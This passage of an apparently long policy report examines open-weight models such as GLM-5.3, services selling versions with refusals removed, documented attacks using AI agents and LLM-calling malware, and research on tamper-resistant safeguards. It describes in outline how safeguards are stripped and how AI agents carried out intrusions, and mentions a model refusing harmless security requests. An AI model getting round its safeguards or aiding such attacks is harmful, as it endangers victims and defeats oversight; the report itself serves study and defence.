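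The lower cost of the GLM models helps attackers. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, at the developers' advertised prices. The Japanese institute found a smaller saving with GLM-5.3, which cost $3.70 on average to reach the lowest scoring level, about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8, even though it used more text.

### Which of Anthropic's findings others have reproduced

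Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to hosted models, so a warning about the dangers of a rival's open-weight model could help its business. The warning also supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic's findings therefore deserve more trust where others have obtained similar results.

CAISI and the Japanese institute both found that GLM-5.3 can build working exploits, and the institute has no competing model to sell. Z.ai's own scores agree with theirs. Z.ai has a commercial reason to make its model look capable, but the institute's average was only slightly lower than Z.ai's. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks so far.

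CAISI's assessment supports Anthropic's finding about the model's ability, but it was not a check on Anthropic's experiments. CAISI published it on 17 September, 12 days before Anthropic's study. Le Fil IA nevertheless writes that CAISI confirmed Anthropic's conclusions.

Other testers' results partly support Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. Irregular met no refusals from the same model, and AISI ran into few obstacles when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither repeated Anthropic's measurements, so Anthropic is the only source for the range of 64 to 100 percent and for the failure of the same techniques against Claude, which is the result most useful to Anthropic as a seller. The count of 50 exploits against 56 and the $20.40 attack also come only from Anthropic.

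Z.ai did not immediately respond when a reporter asked about Irregular's findings. The company had already conceded part of the criticism in August, when it described the model's abilities as a reason for delay and said it would lose control of the weights. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China's AI industry needed stronger checks and more safety testing, and expected its leading laboratories to introduce corrective measures.

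### What defenders gain

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 mainly as a tool for defence, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai found 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, some of them about 40 years old. The affected software includes the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. SC Media describes 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high severity, but Axios says that Z.ai rated more than 1,000 as critical or high.

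Finding a flaw helps a defender only if someone repairs it, and many open-source projects depend on volunteers with little time or money. Z.ai offers to scan their code with a GLM model. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) adds that companies could use GLM-5.3 to search their own systems for hidden weaknesses more cheaply. AISI notes that an organisation can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, and that the developer cannot withdraw the model later.

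Weak refusals can also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the guardrails on leading US models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2.

The value of such help is disputed. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

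Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders, but argue that its lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do. Defenders can gain a great deal without open weights. Participants in Anthropic's restricted programme used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The programme helps the organisations Anthropic selects, but everyone else benefits only after the software's makers release fixes and users install them.

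Security teams usually have more known flaws than they can repair at once, so they rank them by severity and by signs that attackers are exploiting them. The Japanese institute suggests that teams also consider whether an open-weight model has built a working exploit for a flaw in tests, after checking that their systems contain the flaw. The institute has not tested whether this would lead teams to repair the right flaws sooner.

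## Abliteration.ai, a company that sells access to modified models

GLM-5.3 is too large for most home computers, so many people can't run a free modified copy themselves. Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, California, runs a modified GLM-5.3 on its own servers and openly sells access to it under its own name.

### What the company sells

Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the modified GLM-5.3 went on sale on 31 August 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* that subscriptions start at $20 a month, which is close to what Kriminal and Luciferus charge on criminal forums. Customers type requests in a web browser or connect their own programs through an API, but they can't download the modified weights.

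A customer therefore doesn't need special hardware or to know how to modify a model. Customers may still need skill to turn the answers into an attack, as the forum users studied by Hughes and colleagues did. However, most of those users' chatbots ran on weaker models than GLM-5.3.

The company advertises the model for "offensive cyber, red teaming, and agent testing". Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that, according to the company, some of the strongest early demand came from testing AI agents like those that banks and other large businesses use. A tester might use a jailbreak or prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads, to try to make such an agent take unauthorised actions.

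The company promises on its website that GLM-5.3's reasoning and coding abilities "carry over unchanged", citing its own benchmark results. Fame Systems notes that nobody outside the company can confirm that it did the modification itself. Other modified versions of GLM-5.3 are available free, so customers are mainly paying for the hosting.

A spokesperson told Wright that the company's models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company is also working to prevent violence, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. It has not announced a block on malware requests.

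### What journalists obtained

TechCrunch tested the service within days of the launch and obtained code for stealing passwords saved in Google's Chrome browser (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*). The models also answered a request about growing a dangerous pathogen. Neither Wright nor Mills mentions how many attempts the password code took or whether anyone ran it, so the result belongs at level 2 on the scale of evidence.

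This kind of code is also a poor measure of what the service adds, because older chatbots on criminal forums wrote similar scripts. Neither Wright nor Mills reports how the original GLM-5.3 answered the same request, so the test doesn't show how much difference the modification made.

Mills makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The article's summary says "independent testing" showed that the service could strip the safeguards from major models in under ten minutes. Further down, Mills attributes that result to the Financial Times and Alice, whose tests in May used other models and a free tool. The ten-minute figure wouldn't apply to the service anyway, because the company has already removed the safeguards from the models it offers.

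Renascence's news brief *Open-weight AI models now sold with safety filters stripped* (2026) describes the modified GLM-5.3 as "reportedly easy to misuse for malware instructions". The remark is second-hand, and "instructions" could mean a program or an explanation of how one works, so it supports nothing above level 1.

Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 is a second, indirect piece of evidence. Wright reports that Anthropic's researchers used abliteration and other techniques to get past the model's guardrails, and that the modified version failed every test of whether it would refuse questionable requests. However, the researchers used their own copy, not Abliteration.ai's, and these tests measured only refusals.

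### Checks the service could make

Because Abliteration.ai hosts its model, it could filter requests for malware, keep records and close accounts, which the uploaders on Hugging Face cannot do. Mills calls the removal of the safeguards "permanent", which is true of the altered weights, but the company could still filter requests before they reach the model.

The table compares its choices with the practice and powers of companies that host safety-trained models.

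| Check | Abliteration.ai | Hosted safety-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Deliberately suppressed | Intact |
| Announced limits on content | Child sexual abuse and self-harm | Malware as well |
| Identity | No standard check | OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for the models best at exploits |
| Records | No prompts or answers in regular use | The provider can keep logs and search them for misuse |

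The registration rule described in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* covers only the most capable models. Anyone can open an ordinary account with OpenAI or Anthropic, but the models available through it still have refusals and filters. Abliteration.ai has removed the refusals without adding an identity check for customers.

Reports differ on the company's plans for identity checks. SC Media writes that it has not yet put robust verification in place, which suggests that it may do so later. According to Fame Systems, the company considers such checks a poor way to tell legitimate use from abuse, and warns that barriers to access could exclude smaller providers.

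For regular access, the company stores only operational metadata, a term that usually covers details such as the time and size of a request. This helps security testers, whose prompts may describe unfixed vulnerabilities in a client's network, because the company can't leak prompts it hasn't stored. But if a subscriber used the service in a crime, investigators might find no record of what the model had written, just as with a downloaded model.

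Business customers can add a control layer that lets them set their own rules, hide sensitive data and keep logs. A bank could use it to supervise its staff. The layer does little to protect others from a malicious customer, who would leave it off.

### The company's argument

The company's co-founder, whom SC Media identifies only as Devon, argues that defenders need to "move as fast as possible" by modelling what bad actors do. Testing whether a system withstands an attack requires someone to produce the attack, and a model that refuses to write malicious material can't help with that.

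Ordinary guardrails block some legitimate work. Wright reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology.

An uncensored model isn't the only option when other models refuse to help. Hugging Face turned to the original GLM-5.2 when US models refused to help with its breach investigation. Abliteration.ai advertises its model for work that "other models refuse to do", but the original GLM-5.3 often doesn't refuse that work either, so the modified version may add little for a professional.

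A modified model could add more when the test material is itself openly malicious. A bank testing whether its customer-service agent can resist a fraudster needs many varied messages of the kind a fraudster might send. NPR mentions a comparable use outside computer security, in which law enforcement uses a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

SC Media reports, without naming companies, that some security companies find uncensored models valuable for advanced red teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models (train them further for their own purposes). Fine-tuning takes more work, but it lets the security company decide what the model will do, and a company that runs the model itself doesn't have to send clients' secrets to a startup.

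### Whether defenders need access without verification

Customers with these defensive uses need a model that answers their requests, but they don't need to be anonymous to the provider. A bank, a police force or a company hired to test a network can usually prove its identity, and a penetration tester already needs the client's permission before starting.

Fasano and colleagues describe a restricted programme in which selected organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws. This is the best evidence that defenders can work under such conditions, but it isn't conclusive because Anthropic chose who took part. An independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program might not have been invited.

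Abliteration.ai's worry about excluding smaller organisations therefore has some merit as an objection to a programme open only to selected partners, but less as an objection to an identity check, which could be open to anyone willing to give a name. An identity check would mainly burden people with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as a researcher who fears a lawsuit from the maker of faulty software, and they could still run a model privately if they had the hardware.

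The company is right that an identity check can't reveal what a customer intends. A qualified tester may also be a criminal, and a criminal may use someone else's account. Banks check identities because a known customer is easier to investigate and to keep out after a first offence. Identity checks would help here in the same way only if the company could find out about offences, and a service that keeps no prompts would have no way to tell which customers had asked for ransomware.

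Verification and records are thus useful mostly in combination, and the stronger objection to using both is the risk to the confidentiality of clients' data. To reduce this risk, the company could screen requests automatically as they arrive and keep only those that look criminal, although the filter would also catch many red-team requests by mistake. It could also require business customers to keep the logs themselves, using the control layer it already sells. A determined attacker could still rent hardware and run a free copy, but both measures would make the easiest route less attractive.

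### The critics

Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them for harm. Alice's tests partly support the comparison, since modified models often warned that a request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. But his criticism applies equally to the thousands of modified models that anyone can already download, so it is an incomplete argument against this service in particular.

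Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor who hosts an AI podcast, told followers that the launch was a "nightmare scenario" that would create a grey market in jailbroken versions of well-known models. That market has existed since 2023. Sellers such as Xanthorox had to hide which model they used, but Abliteration.ai doesn't have to because Z.ai's licence permits the resale.

Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, finds it "alarming" that US companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Wright writes that at the time of the launch, no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and a new system of voluntary safety checks before release exempted open models.

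McGuire's criticism is the most practical of the three. US authorities can't recall GLM-5.3, but they can regulate a company in California. *Guardrails Under Test* proposes obligations for companies that run models for customers, as well as for developers. Such a rule wouldn't affect the free copies, and a seller in another country might take over the business. But it would still affect the buyers who benefit most from the service, those who can't run a model of this size themselves.

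Mills takes a milder view, arguing that the company makes the gap between trained safeguards and what users can remove "visible, but it does not create it". This fairly describes abliteration, but Mills leaves out the hardware, which is a bigger obstacle than the editing for a model as large as GLM-5.3.

### The cheaper version of October 2026

On 23 October the company released a second, cheaper model, which it again recommended to defenders. Wright describes it as a less expensive version of the first but doesn't give the price. But according to the company's announcement, it is a modified version of a different open-weight model, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The test results for GLM-5.3 therefore don't apply to it, and TechCrunch ran its test the month before the new model's release.

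Wright objected mainly to the timing. That same week, researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about seven in ten websites. Some site owners took their sites offline while they installed the fix. Wright argued that attackers as well as defenders might be interested in a cheaper model without refusals.

The timing favoured attackers in one respect. Site owners urgently needed to install the fix that week, which takes no uncensored model, while attackers had to turn a newly published flaw into an exploit before owners finished. Defenders could also have used the model, for instance to check that a repaired site withstood an attack. Wright doesn't report anyone using it against the PHP flaws, or any test of whether it could have written an exploit for them.

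## What is known about use by real attackers

Documented attacks with uncensored models are rare. The clearest case is BOSSAI, a hacking campaign that the security company Acronis described in November 2026. Much more is known about attackers who misused ordinary safety-trained models, because the companies that host those models can read their customers' requests. Most of the many claims about criminal use of uncensored models are forecasts or are based on forum discussions.

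### An attacker who turned to abliterated models

Acronis' *BOSSAI* traces the campaign to one person in Taiwan who ran 12 AI agents. Some built and maintained the infrastructure, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. They targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities and military systems. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers, and the theft of medical and other personal data.

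The operator used commercial models to build the infrastructure, but those models refused every request to find or exploit a vulnerability. Chinese open-weight models also refused to help with hacking, so the operator ran abliterated models locally. Acronis says these were less effective and short of computing power. The agents produced large amounts of output and often made mistakes. They had instructions not to bother the operator. They passed over a Honduran military base as out of scope.

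This is the best available evidence at level 4, use in a real attack. The operator also used open-source penetration testing platforms, so it is uncertain how much the abliterated models contributed to any one breach. The case is also better evidence about breaking into systems than about malware, because the operator turned to abliterated models for requests about vulnerabilities.

A laboratory test supports Acronis's view that the modified models were less effective. The security company Tracebit ran 82 attacks on a simulated cloud network for *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*, published in September 2026. The original Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, gained administrator access in 20.5 percent of its runs, and abliterated versions did so in 2.3 percent. Given the total, these percentages fit 8 successes in 39 runs and 1 in 43. If the runs were independent and the models equally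 good, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time.

Abliteration causes small losses in ability that hardly show in tests of general knowledge, but they may add up over the many steps of an attack. Tracebit's result comes from one fairly small model, and a larger one such as GLM-5.3 might lose less.

### Why so few cases are on record

When someone runs a model privately, its developer gets no logs. The victim sees the effects of the attack, and the finished malware rarely shows which model wrote it.

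Investigators therefore depend on attackers' mistakes. Acronis could study BOSSAI in detail because the operator's infrastructure was exposed. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses records of prompts that Cisco Talos collected from attackers' own computers. The analysis covers cloud-based AI, with applications including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Such evidence over-represents careless attackers and software that keeps records.

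Some attackers run models on other people's computers, which makes them harder to identify because an investigator who traces an attack to the model may find only the server's owner. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a Rapid7 scan from 10 November 2026. Of 7,675 Ollama servers left open to the internet, 4,209 showed signs of access by strangers. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Neither report shows that the hijacked models were uncensored.

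Published cases can't show how attackers divide their work between hosted and private models, because most use of private models would be invisible. The lack of cases is also no evidence that many attackers have switched to private models.

### Malware that calls a language model while it runs

Most malware contains all its code when it reaches the victim. A few programs instead contact a language model during the attack and run the commands or code it returns. Analysts can often tell which model such a program uses, because the program has to specify where to send its requests.

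Ukraine's cyber emergency team, CERT-UA, found the first known example in a real attack. Its *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025) describes emails that reached Ukrainian government bodies in July 2025 and appeared to come from a ministry official. The attachment contained LameHug, a program that collects information about a computer, copies documents and sends them to the attackers. CERT-UA attributes the activity, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Google links to the Russian government.

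LameHug obtained its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. That is the name of the standard release, and CERT-UA mentions no modification. One variant of the malware had "uncensored" in its file name, but only as part of its disguise as an image generator. The commands copied documents and listed the computer's hardware, which are also routine administrative tasks, so the requests may never have triggered the model's refusal training.

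The model was open-weight, but LameHug reached it through Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have cut the malware off. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls LameHug PROMPTSTEAL, says the attackers probably used stolen access tokens.

PromptLock received more attention but was not made by a criminal. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it believed PromptLock was the first AI-powered ransomware. According to ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware*, PromptLock used a local copy of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released that month, to write scripts that searched, stole and encrypted files. Again, this is the name of the original model, not of an uncensored version.

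Two days later ESET learned that PromptLock had come from NYU. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and his colleagues had built it to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) reports that ESET's researchers then called PromptLock a proof of concept, not "fully operational malware deployed in the wild". They still described it as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

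Google's analysts have described several more programs. PROMPTFLUX uses Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. It was unfinished when Google found it and couldn't break into a computer or network. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. QUIETVAULT steals developers' passwords and access tokens, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more. HONESTCUE, which Google found in September 2025, gets code from Gemini and runs it in memory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

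| Malware | Model | Apparent state of the model | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Standard open-weight release | Attacks on Ukrainian government bodies |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss-20b | Standard open-weight release | University prototype |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | Hosted original | In development |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools on the victim's computer | Depends on the victim | Real attacks |
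| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Hosted original | Experimental |

A newer example is the Windows malware CLOSEDQUORUM. Capstone Technologies Group's *CLOSEDQUORUM and CAIRN Mark the First Reported Autonomous AI C2 Implant* relays Talos's finding that the malware consults four language-model services for instructions, where ordinary malware would contact a server its operator controls. Using four services may help it keep working if a provider closes one account.

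None of these programs is known to have used a model with its refusals removed. Criminals may still write malware with uncensored models, but a program that such a model wrote in advance, like the output of the malware generators on GitHub, would not need to contain any reference to the model.

### Attacks that used hosted models

Many attackers have got substantial help from models with their refusals intact. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 percent of them, or about 560, had used AI to make malware or other attack tools. The figure includes accounts whether or not their tools worked. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators, so the study omits anyone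 they missed.

Some attackers used models for much more than writing code. In August 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to develop, improve and distribute several kinds of ransomware. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) later described a Chinese state-sponsored group's operation, which the company had detected that September.

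Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a group whose activity matches public reports on the Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware, then changed and rebuilt any program the products recognised. The case shows attackers using a safety-trained model, Claude, to improve malware during a real campaign.

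In another case, attackers breached a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic suspects the attackers of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In a third case, Chinese-speaking operators, including two computer science undergraduates, set up agents that searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. One of their workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

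Anthropic banned the accounts involved in these operations, but some attackers had time to do serious damage first. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's stolen access key for about three weeks. A French-speaking activist used stolen keys to attack political organisations for a month and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. Activity on a stolen key appears to the provider to come from the key's legitimate owner.

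Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more heavily protected Fable and Mythos models during this period. This may be because of the safeguards, but Fable 5 had been available only since June and access to Mythos was restricted.

Google's analysts describe a similar range of misuse by groups linked to Iran, China and North Korea. The Iranian group MuddyWater asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of one of its control servers and an encryption key. Google used these details to disrupt the wider campaign. A group running its own model would not have revealed those details to Google. An update from Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), says that in late 2025 attackers were becoming more productive at developing malware, conducting reconnaissance and deceiving victims.

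*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The case came to light without OpenAI's help, when the research group OALABS received a copy of his working files from a hijacked computer he was using for attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. His requests were vague and showed little skill, and the models supplied much of the expertise he lacked, including exploit code.

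The BOSSAI operator got constant refusals, while the man in Ethiopia got almost none. Refusal training can therefore seriously hinder some attackers and barely slow others. An uncensored model removes the uncertainty about refusals, but it can add little for someone whose requests the hosted models already answer.

### Whether private models give attackers something new

Anthropic judges the uplift from AI by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. The alternatives to compare an uncensored model with include hosted models and malware that criminals can buy.

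Hosted providers keep records, so an attacker who uses a hosted model risks exposing methods, goals and targets if the provider later finds the account. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that this risk helped to limit criminals' use of AI agents. Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 removed it because it was the first open-weight model widely seen as able to work independently through long tasks. Someone could train it to accept any request and run it on eight data-centre chips. Saxe expects a black market in private access to such models to follow.

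Security researchers made similar arguments in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Travis Lanham, founder of the company Armadin, said an attacker could run GLM-5.2 with "zero visibility to any provider or defender". Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon said criminals could now build tools they used to buy from one another. Stokel-Walker reports that George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, went further in November, telling a conference that frontier capability was now available to anyone "with no guardrails". These statements describe what attackers can do, and none documents an attack.

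Saxe's assumption that logging deterred attackers is hard to test. Anthropic's cases show that state groups, criminals and activists used Claude despite the logs, though some used stolen keys, which helped hide their identities. But attackers who avoided hosted models because of the logs would not appear in Anthropic's records, so these cases don't refute the assumption.

The opposing argument is that malware was never scarce, since criminals could already buy ready-made programs and get some scripts free. Uren describes how quickly suppliers recover from police operations. Police disrupted Bumblebee, a program that installs other malware, in May 2024, and it was back by October. SystemBC returned within three months and DanaBot within six. When police shut down the Rhadamanthys infostealer, its customers had newer products to choose from, though switching took time and effort.

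If buyers can replace malware this easily, they gain little from a model that writes more of it. Much of the AI-generated malware that researchers had seen in real use was also not "that good right now", according to Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint. He told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily GLM-5.2 could be misused, but that attackers' skill in using AI had not caught up with their ambitions.

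Saxe accepts that no single task holds cybercrime back, but argues that an agent can speed up many tasks at once, including breaking in, moving through a network and talking to fraud victims. The low price of malware does not refute this argument, because an attacker who buys it still has to do all the other work.

Anthropic's evidence supports that part of Saxe's argument. The attacks it describes used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched flaws, but AI did much of the work. Some breaches took two or three hours, and individual operators handled dozens of victims at once. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from the attacks. The man in Ethiopia is a counterexample to Baker's point about skill, since he broke into 14 companies without being very skilled.

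However, all this evidence comes from hosted models. It shows that capable agents help attackers, but it doesn't show that removing refusals or running a model privately helps them much more. The BOSSAI campaign shows that abliterated models can replace hosted ones that refuse, though with worse results. Uren believes the man in Ethiopia could have achieved the same automation with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer, but that is a prediction. In Tracebit's test, a later Qwen model succeeded in about a fifth of its runs, and abliterated versions almost never did.

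Low success rates may be enough for some crimes. An attacker who doesn't care which companies fall victim can try hundreds of them, and a failed attempt with a privately run model does the attacker little harm. Someone who must get into one specific ministry undetected can't work that way. Private uncensored models are therefore more likely to help criminals who don't need a specific target first, unless better models make up for the losses that Tracebit measured.

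### Evidence that would decide the question

A controlled experiment could directly measure how much a model helps attackers. Researchers would have people of similar skill carry out the same attack in an isolated network. One group would use only web searches and existing tools. A second group would also have a hosted model, and a third would have a private uncensored model instead of the hosted one. The researchers would record how many people in each group completed the attack and how long they took. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much more or less a private uncensored model helps than a hosted one.

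Such a study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20 to 40 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It couldn't measure the value of secrecy, because its participants would face no risk of arrest.

The best evidence of attackers' use of private models would be computers that police seize or attackers leave exposed. If Saxe is right, computers found from late 2026 onwards should contain more private models than those found before GLM-5.2's release in June, especially if they belonged to experienced attackers with the most to hide. Investigators would need to report every machine they examined, including those without AI tools, because notable cases alone can't show a trend.

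Account bans offer another way to test whether attackers depend on hosted models. After a provider cuts off an attacker, investigators can sometimes follow the rest of the campaign through its servers and victims. If the campaign slowed down or stopped, access to the hosted model had mattered. If it quickly resumed at the same pace, that would suggest that a private model or another stolen account was an adequate substitute. A recovered machine could show which one the attacker had used.

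## Which protections survive once a model can be downloaded

Banning an account does not stop an attacker who already has a copy of the model. Dombrowski and colleagues sort protections by how much control each one requires over the environment where the model runs. Every downloaded copy starts with the protections that are part of the weights, but not with those that consist of software and rules around the model.

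| Protection | What it should stop | Who controls it | Once a user has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Answers to harmful requests | The developer, until release | Present at first, but the user can remove it |
| Training to resist tampering | Removal of the refusals | The developer, until release | Fails against determined tampering |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Learning dangerous facts | The developer, during training | Largely survives in tests on biology, with no test on malware |
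| Filters | Harmful requests and answers | The hosting provider | Gone |
| Monitoring and account bans | Continued misuse | The hosting provider | Gone |
| Access for vetted users only | Use by strangers | The hosting provider | Gone |

### Refusal training

Refusal training stops people who ask for something openly harmful without modifying the model. Dombrowski and colleagues at the non-profit research group FAR.AI measured how much of this protection remains after tampering. They asked Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models 516 questions about cyberattacks before and after removing the safeguards. They tested the models' knowledge of computer security separately, with multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25 percent. The table shows, for each model, the modified version that answered the most questions about attacks.

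| Model | Attack questions answered, original | Attack questions answered, modified | Knowledge score, original | Knowledge score, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 71% | 36% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 98% | 46% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 100% | 57% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5% | 87% | 62% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21% | 100% | 53% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21% | 99% | 63% | 64% |

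The knowledge scores changed by at most one percentage point. On the researchers' measure, which multiplies compliance by accuracy, the safety gap in computer security is 0.24 for the smallest Llama model and 0.51 for the two largest.

These results are at level 1 on the scale of evidence. A language model wrote the questions, which were open-ended ones about attacks rather than requests for a finished program. Alice found a similar increase, from 5.8 to 98 percent, over a wider range of harmful requests.

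### Training meant to resist tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards harder to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, tested how well some of them work. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models and searched for the most harmful result in each case. A modified model counted only if it kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general-knowledge test. Without that rule, a model that answered everything but had lost most of its abilities would have counted as a success for the attacker.

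Tampering succeeded on all 21 models. On Souly and colleagues' scale, where 0 means no help and 1 means full help, every model's highest score was above 0.74. In preliminary tests of two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the highest scores were 0.88 and 0.93.

Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The most resistant of these lowered the worst result by 0.12, but even before anyone tampered with it, it answered only about 18 percent of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45 percent for the ordinary version. The team also applied seven published defences to three models. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

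The defences did better against mild tampering. In one model, a carefully tuned defence cut the harmfulness score after a weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Another defence slightly reduced the damage from retraining on harmless data. Such methods could help a company adapt a model without accidentally removing the model's refusals, but they would not stop a criminal.

University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* overstates the range of the test by describing the 21 models as among the most popular open-weight models and the result as a failure of their built-in safeguards. Besides the five research versions, the 21 included base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Most of the evidence also comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the main score covers harmful requests in general, with no separate figure for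 malware.

Hossain and colleagues give a good reason to distrust developers' claims that their defences resist tampering. They cite a review which found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile retraining, but that the best of these defences held for only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

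Another approach is to keep the model from ever learning dangerous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The researchers came from the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, which developed the model behind the original WormGPT.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on the full collection of text and removed documents related to biological weapons before training the others. The stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. The other filter added a classifier in the final stage of training to recover harmless documents the list had caught. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power that training did.

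The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that gave them no answer options to compare. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. They then retrained the models on text about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards.

The University of Oxford quotes Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". In the paper, O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious, writing that 10,000 training steps is not very much in absolute terms and that someone able to run 100 could almost certainly run more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. The biology collection they used came from a set that cost more than $200,000 to make.

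Filtering also failed to stop the models from using information they were given. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. An additional form of safety training prevented this, but no defence stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The tests measured only whether models could answer multiple-choice questions about relevant biology, which takes much less ability than making a weapon.

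### Whether filtering would work for malware

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general habits such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. They did not test computer security, and most of the skill needed to write malware fits neither description. It is precise, but it comes from a very large part of the data, because malware is made of the same operations as ordinary software.

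Ransomware finds and copies files, as backup programs do, and encrypts them, as privacy tools do. Filtering every document about files, encryption and passwords out of the training data would also remove much of what a model needs to help programmers. A narrower filter could remove only malware and discussions of it, but a good programming model might still be able to combine these ordinary functions into ransomware.

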